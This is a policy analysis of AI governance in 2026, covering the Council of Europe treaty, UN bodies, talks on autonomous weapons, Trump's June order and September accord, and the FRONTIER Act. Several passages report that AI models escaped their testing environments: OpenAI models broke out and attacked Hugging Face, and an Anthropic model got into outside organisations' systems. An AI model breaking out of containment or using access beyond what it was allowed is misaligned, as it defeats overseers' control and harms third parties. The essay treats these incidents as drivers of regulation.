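The International AI Safety Report has influenced law mostly indirectly, and few, if any, statutes cite it as the reason for a duty. Ministers at the Seoul summit welcomed an interim version. California's expert group cited the first full edition in 2025, and SB 53 followed from that group's advice. The term "evidence dilemma", which the Carnegie Endowment applied to California, comes from the same edition.

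### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. It is a real treaty, and governments that ratify it take on legal duties. They must:

- keep AI consistent with human rights, and protect elections and courts from its misuse;
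- make sure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest a decision, and can complain to an authority;
- have measures for assessing and reducing risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate";
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban;
- appoint an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years.

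Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". American negotiators had pushed for this latitude. Governments are using it differently, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway says it will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. A bank that uses AI to reject loan applications could therefore have quite different duties in Norway and Ukraine, even after both countries ratify the treaty.

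The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they are still supposed to respect international law in those activities. Research on unreleased systems is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An escape like the one in July might fall under that exception, but nobody has had to decide yet.

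On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. Phrases such as "as appropriate" leave most of the content to national law. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, because the convention gives no court the power to rule on it. A government can leave with a few months' notice.

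Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention has been slow, and by 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved EU accession on 11 March, according to CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory in June. The signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed under Biden.

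The treaty takes effect three months or slightly more after its fifth ratification, provided that at least three of the five are by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but is not a member state, so at least three of the other four must be. Even if four countries had ratified the treaty on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it was not binding on anyone in December 2026.

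When the treaty takes effect, it may change little inside the EU, where the AI Act already imposes most of the same requirements. The treaty could matter more in countries such as Moldova or Montenegro, which have no comparable law.

Warnings about loss of control had little to do with the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Council began studying a possible treaty in 2019, and the treaty's preamble deals with discrimination, surveillance, censorship and privacy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) criticises the treaty for not specifically addressing human extinction.

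### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

António Guterres cited the developers' warnings when he announced an advisory board in the summer of 2023. The board recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025. The UN bodies are therefore easier to trace to the warnings than the European treaty, though governments gave them a remit much wider than catastrophic risks.

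The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They include Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They assess published evidence on non-military AI and have no power to inspect laboratories, demand documents or propose rules that states must follow.

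Their first report took three months to write, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. They presented it in Geneva on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*), and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do.

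More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the two-day meeting. They produced no binding agreement and had not met to negotiate one. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three international lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk!, compares the participants' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy grounded in human-rights law. The joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan's. The statements had very little on where governments might deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. The most common theme was access to the technology, and *Dialogue as Governance* suggests that this is where the Dialogue could obtain commitments. It meets again in New York in May 2027.

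The conference decides nothing, but it matters because it is the first forum with a General Assembly mandate in which every government can discuss AI. Small countries had no say in most of the earlier texts. Its weakness as a response to the warnings is that the countries with the most capable models don't need it, and American officials had already rejected the idea behind it.

China has meanwhile proposed a body of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate standards, not as an inspectorate. It would give China more influence over those standards, which is probably one of its purposes, but the statements in Geneva showed that developing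 countries do want access to the technology.

### Appeals for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

On 22 September 2025 Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 scientists and politicians, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed it. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce these limits strongly. They suggested candidates such as self-replication, control of nuclear weapons and mass surveillance, but did not settle on a list. This helped the call attract signatures, but also made it harder for any government to agree to it.

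Within days, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded for the United States, telling the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any global red line.

A month after Ressa's announcement, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and much more drastic statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this prohibition would have no end date, so it needs stronger evidence of danger. Someone would also have to decide when scientists had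 reached a consensus.

Campaigners in 2026 tried to answer the most common objection to a pause, that whoever stops first loses. Protesters in San Francisco asked the heads of the leading laboratories to promise to pause if all the others did. At the Delhi summit Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Neither idea has persuaded the governments that matter most, those of the United States and China. Kratsios again rejected global governance in Delhi, and Beijing dismissed calls to slow development. Britain's AI minister claimed that his country had in effect already banned superintelligence.

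### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Efforts to restrict weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's decision are the longest-running test of whether warnings about AI can produce a treaty. In the spring of 2013, a group of charities started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called on countries to suspend development of such weapons. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs, agreed to discuss the subject, and the first talks took place in May 2014.

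The early warnings therefore helped put the subject on the agenda, but the best-known one came too late to do so, because diplomats had already been meeting for over a year. In that open letter, from July 2015, thousands of AI researchers, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

They kept meeting, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2021 they failed to agree on negotiations. Supporters of a treaty took the issue to the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote but can't make them binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for the latest resolution on 29 October 2026.

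A decision was due at a CCW conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the issue, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of two years and a draft by 2028. The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

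By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The conference ran through the night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Delegates asked experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years and left open whether it would be legally binding.

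Observers disagreed about the outcome. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, presented it as a start, while Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) stressed the failure to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. The Guardian called it a collapse and blamed Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blamed the United States, an account that fits the American proposal better.

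The pessimists have the stronger case. Diplomats have progressed from discussing whether to write rules to writing them, but every sentence will still need consensus, so a country that dislikes binding terms can block them without leaving the talks.

In 1995 the same convention's parties did agree to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. No major power depended on those lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine have spent years adding autonomy to the drones they use against each other. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

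### Why states resist binding terms

The most serious practical objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone is autonomous depends on its software. An update could, within hours, allow the same aircraft to attack without an operator's approval.

Large training runs are easier to detect because they need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and compare power use with a developer's records. But a limit on computation could miss capable models, as the European threshold can. Inspections could also expose trade and military secrets.

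Governments have sometimes accepted binding treaties that they couldn't verify. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Most countries still consider it worth having, because it makes such weapons illegitimate and gives others grounds to act when they discover a violation. That is a good argument for banning autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for limiting superintelligence, because a single undetected violation might cause the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

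Rivalry makes each of these doubts worse, since a government that suspects its rival of cheating will want to keep its own options open. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty against landmines because they feared Russia, which had never joined. But the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in 1972, when they trusted each other very little, because each could watch the other by satellite and both wanted to avoid the cost of an unlimited arms race. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody was given the job of checking compliance with this political statement, but neither side wanted AI to control that decision.

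Kratsios objects on grounds of sovereignty, so his objection applies even to rules that inspectors could verify. The usual reply is that a treaty binds only countries that consent to it. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not they sign any new agreement. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm.

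Their argument has the advantage of not requiring proof that catastrophe is likely. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the principle, and even a government that accepted the duty could claim to satisfy it by funding research. They also understate what governments had done by describing Biden's order as limited to matters such as fraud, disinformation and cybersecurity, although its reporting rule covered models that could evade human control.

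Countries that want binding rules could write a treaty without the holdouts, as other countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, yet the landmine treaty helped reduce production and trade well beyond its members. This approach is much less promising for frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models. Other countries could still set conditions for selling those models in their markets, as the EU does, but they couldn't control how the companies train them.

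## 2026: US federal reviews, the White House accord and bills in Congress

Donald Trump's administration spent 2025 removing federal AI rules and trying to stop states from writing their own. In June 2026 it asked developers for early access to their most capable models and ordered one company to cut off foreign users of two models. In September it signed a safety accord with six companies. In Congress, members of both parties proposed letting the Commerce Department suspend dangerous models. As of 6 December, developers still had no standing federal duty to test their models for severe risks or to report accidents.

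### What moved the administration

The first cause was a jump in models' ability to hack computers. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was too good at hacking. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects Trump's order of 2 June with reports that the newest models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* says officials are understood to have drawn up the order because of Anthropic's models.

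Officials used blander language. In the order, Trump says advanced AI makes the country stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". He does not mention extinction or misaligned goals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership.

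The second cause came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model also got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. People had been predicting this kind of behaviour since Bostrom's book. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball attributes the alarm in Washington partly to such incidents and partly to developers' calls to slow down, above all those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack.

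These events influenced this administration more than the earlier warnings had. Trump's officials knew of the 2023 statement on extinction when they repealed Biden's reporting rule, and Vice-President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025. Sixteen months later, the administration wanted to examine models before release. Security officials also find it easier to take a hacking tool seriously than an argument about what a superintelligence might want.

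The warnings still mattered, though less visibly. Anthropic had repeatedly told people what Mythos could do, so officials learned of the danger from a company that was already looking for it. When members of Congress wanted a bill, they could borrow definitions and procedures that safety researchers and state legislators had spent three years working out. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents opened a policy window, and the people who had given the warnings already had proposals ready.

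### The order of 2 June

In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper and colleagues. The final order allows the government 30 days to review a model, while one draft allowed up to 90, according to reports cited by TechTarget.

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which was to work roughly as follows:

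1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American networks, decides. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
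4. The developer then gives the model to "trusted partners", whom it and the government choose together. Companies that run critical infrastructure are the obvious candidates, since they could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers do.

The 30 days come before release to these partners, which comes before any public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

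Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can find that a model is dangerous and tell the developer so, but the order gives them no power to delay its release. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

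The Biden order that Trump revoked required companies to report the results of tests they had chosen to run. Trump's order lets the government examine the model itself, which could reveal much more, but only if the company agrees. It defines a dangerous model by cyber abilities alone, while Biden's definition also covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control. A model that could help design a virus but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside Trump's order. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas it could work that out in advance from Biden's compute threshold.

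The rest of the order is mostly about defence. Agencies must protect their own networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where government and industry share newly found software flaws and decide which to repair first. Prosecutors are to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. None of this came with new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

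The best argument for this approach is speed, since Trump could start it without Congress. The NSA can also compare a model with secret knowledge of how real attackers work, which no outside auditor has. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order as voluntary and phased. Companies may also show more to an agency that can't punish them for what it finds.

The Congressional Research Service warns that big developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find important problems. It adds that federal systems would become a target because they would hold sensitive details about the most capable models. The risk that developers decline seems the most serious, because careless companies have the most reason to stay away and the government would then know least about their models.

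### How voluntary the reviews are

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public that week. The company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An AP report in KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* called the directive the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

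The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description. The company said the directive cited "national security authorities". Export controls normally cover what leaves the country, but American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

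Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had moved to the licensing regime its order had ruled out. That goes slightly too far, since a licensing system would include published criteria and a way to apply, whereas Anthropic received a letter. But the article is right about the administration's power. In the June order, Trump had promised not to use the review as a licence, but he had not promised to leave a model on the market. The promise applies only to its own section of the order, and a later clause leaves every agency's legal authority intact.

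The directive came before the review framework existed, so it was not a penalty for refusing a review. It may have been aimed at Anthropic in particular, since the Pentagon had pressed the company earlier that year to drop contract terms on autonomous weapons. Anthropic later sold newer Fable models to the public, so the suspension did not keep it out of the market permanently. Even so, any developer deciding whether to show the government a model now knows that the government can cut off customers' access to one within days.

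This could make companies either more or less likely to cooperate with the government. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warned that companies could come to feel obliged to join the pre-release reviews and the list of trusted partners. An unnamed lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* expected the opposite, asking why any developer would cooperate in future if Anthropic believed that government tests had produced inaccurate results and still lost its models.

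Officials finished the framework by 3 August, two days after it was due, and invited companies to the White House the next day to discuss it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell which companies take part, how the NSA draws the line, or what officials do when they dislike a result. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It's harder to see why the basic procedure should be secret too.

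The reviews are legally voluntary, but a large developer has strong reasons to agree to them if it sells to the government or fears another letter from the Commerce Department. No company is publicly known to have refused, so it is unclear how much pressure officials would apply to one that did.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the other five companies build the models. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House pledges, did not sign.

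The accord has four layers, which Duball and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describe:

- *Controls.* Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, keeps them from breaking into systems, and gives the responsible staff enough authority to act.
- *Internal audit.* The company checks whether those controls work.
- *External audit.* Independent outsiders assess them as well.
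- *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board reviews reports on the controls.

Banks use a similar arrangement, on the theory that a mistake has to get past several groups with different bosses. The arrangement addresses a weakness in the companies' own frameworks, under which the people who judge a model's safety often answer to the people who want to release it. A board committee could have helped at OpenAI if staff did raise concerns that executives ignored.

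The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. He compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is a voluntary commitment, like the 2023 pledges, which companies kept unevenly.

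Trump gave reporters a reason for leaving oversight to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." This fits poorly with the accord, whose third layer consists of outsiders doing just that. Models too complex for a government inspector are probably too complex for most auditors, and the government could hire any good auditors who do exist.

The accord commits companies to outside audits now, while the Illinois law won't require them until 2028. It also covers alignment, which the June order left out, as well as capabilities. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that "this is a start". Amodei was more guarded and said that ways to address the "very real risks" were still under discussion.

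Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Liability may come first. Lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under a California computer fraud law, and they argue that it is no defence to say the models acted on their own. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If the plaintiffs win, companies could have to pay for such incidents, which no federal policy requires.

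Accounts differ on whether the accord is meant to lead to law. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Open Magazine says the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* mentions scope for legislation later. These accounts are compatible if Trump wants to keep legislation as a threat, which would give the companies a reason to comply with the accord.

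On the same day, Trump signed a separate order that replaces the official term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The order changes only the name and is easy to confuse with the accord, which contains the promises. Mascellino (2026) uses the new term for the accord in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The new name does not mean that anyone has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Anyone reading American policy from now on will need to check which sense an official has in mind, because a ban on "super intelligence" could apply to ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

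The Super Intelligence Force has until 31 December to ensure that outside auditors are hired, and the public can check whether it meets that deadline. The auditors' names alone would reveal little about how strict the audits are, though, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses, pays and can replace it.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was 269 pages long, according to Mollenkamp, and two more members from each party joined in releasing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) opens with a title on frontier AI.

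Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft incorporated many of the safety provisions in state laws but changed the definitions and penalties. The draft also added a voluntary federal programme for testing models, a study of content moderation, and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

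That bargain drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which also called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. The Institute for Law & AI said that Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It also noted how far Obernolte had moved since supporting the 2025 attempt to block state laws and put almost nothing in their place.

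On 23 July he and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the sections on layoffs and content moderation. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". That is a direct reason for the bill, but it explains the urgency better than the content, because the sponsors had published their first draft seven weeks earlier and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) dated its summary of the new bill 21 July.

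The bill's wording shows that much of its content came from states that Congress had tried to overrule. Its definition of a catastrophic risk is California's with small changes, and it keeps the same thresholds for casualties and damage. Its rules for auditors closely resemble those Illinois had just adopted, including the 30-day deadline for publishing a redacted report. Ideas that began with safety researchers therefore reached Congress through the states.

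### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and divides their developers into three groups. All three groups must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California lets companies write all their own rules.

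"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, face the strictest check. At least every six months, a government-licensed verifier must assess whether their precautions are good enough. While an ordinary audit checks only whether a company followed its framework, the verifier judges the framework itself. The stated standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

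If the bill were fully in force, its parts would work together in a case like the July attack, such as a very large developer's model escaping from a test.

1. The developer would have 72 hours from the point at which it reasonably believed it had lost control of the model to report this to the Commerce Department. Nobody would need to be hurt first, as the Californian law requires.
2. If the escape showed that an earlier assessment was wrong, the verifier would send a new report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The developer would then have seven days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough.
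3. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
4. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without warning if there was no time to give one. The developer could demand a hearing.
5. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh evidence. The developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

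Such an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its output, which would make it harder to evade. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could spend ten years in prison. The maximum penalty for ordinary breaches is $1 million per violation per day.

The response to the July attack would probably have stopped at the second step. The attack compromised two companies' systems but didn't threaten mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so the secretary would have had no grounds for an emergency order.

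| | June order and framework | September accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | The NSA, with other agencies | The companies' auditors and boards | The Commerce Department |
| Tests | Government access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Company monitoring, with internal and external audits | Company tests and outside audits, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest |
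| Power to block a release | None under the order | None | Temporary suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not covered, since only cyber abilities count | Left to each company's controls | Not named, though risks from internal use are covered |
| State laws | Unchanged | Unchanged | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Starting date | Framework finished in August 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Main duties a year after enactment |

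Other bills before Congress include the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills and an AI Kill Switch Act introduced days after the Hugging Face attack. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, set out a package that included safety testing before release.

### The case for and against the bill

FRONTIER would fix several faults in the state laws. It would collect reports of near misses, which California mostly does not, and it would let someone other than the company judge whether a safety framework is adequate. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, argued it would give the country uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". State attorneys general would still have a role in enforcement, because those who opted in would receive the reports and could sue.

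The bill might also benefit companies. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer in Anthropic's position would get written reasons, a hearing and access to a judge. But officials could still avoid the procedure by citing national security, as the June directive did, and saying that the restriction had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

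The bill's central standard will be hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Two competent verifiers could produce estimates for the same model that differ by a factor of a thousand. A developer can also always describe enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, that will tend to outweigh a risk it calls tiny. To keep verifiers honest, the bill requires them to be independent of the industry and puts their licences at risk, but it also makes them immune from nearly all lawsuits if an approved model causes a disaster.

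The compute threshold is also flawed because the under secretary may raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, American officials would have to ask Congress for a new law, whereas European regulators can designate a capable model that falls below their threshold.

Recursive self-improvement gets little direct attention. Large developers would have to summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and an emergency order could stop that use. But a model that greatly sped up the design of its successor would count as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to mass casualties or huge damage in one of a few listed ways, such as helping with a weapon or evading control. The agencies advising California's governor would go further and let the state cap recursive self-improvement.

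It isn't clear that anyone could enforce a cap yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another federal proposal, under which the government would have to test models but could not block them. It mainly objects that the proposal depends on methods nobody has developed, including measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and on certified assessors who don't yet exist. FRONTIER has the same problem with its verifiers, which is a reason to start training them now. Incident reports need only a form and someone to read it, so the lack of verifiers is a poor reason to postpone them.

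The strongest objection to the preemption clause is its timing. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write the main regulations, and large developers would not need frameworks or audits until March 2028. The verifiers' assessments would start a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take clients, perhaps in the autumn of 2028. The preemption clause has no such delay, so states could lose the power to enforce their own rules on the day the president signed the bill, up to a year before the main federal duties replaced them. The clause bars states from imposing "new" obligations, and their lawyers would argue that existing ones aren't new. Linking preemption to the date when the federal duties begin would solve this without changing anything else.

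FRONTIER would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will and whose department sent the Anthropic letter. People who think that letter was justified will want the bill's emergency orders because they are quick, but the orders also involve a judge, which gives people who think the letter was arbitrary nearly as good a reason to want them.

### Prospects in the next Congress

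LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, which was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and was still pending in September. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

They face a president who opposes legislation and could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". His first remark fairly describes the problem with writing detailed AI rules into a statute, but it doesn't apply to a bill that leaves the details to regulators who must review them every year.

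The Democrats' victory in the November midterms probably makes a safety bill more likely and broad preemption, which had already brought Trahan criticism, less likely. But neither may be able to pass without the other. Trump has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, and Democrats have little reason to agree unless they get federal duties in exchange. The trade that Obernolte and Trahan attempted is therefore still the most likely basis for a law. A bill limited to audits and incident reports would be easier to pass, because the six companies have already accepted audits in principle and three states already require reports. Advance approval of models looks very unlikely while Trump is in office.

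Another serious incident could change these odds quickly. In June, the administration went from no reviews to a forced suspension in ten days. If a model did real damage in 2027, Congress would have a complete bill ready to take up.
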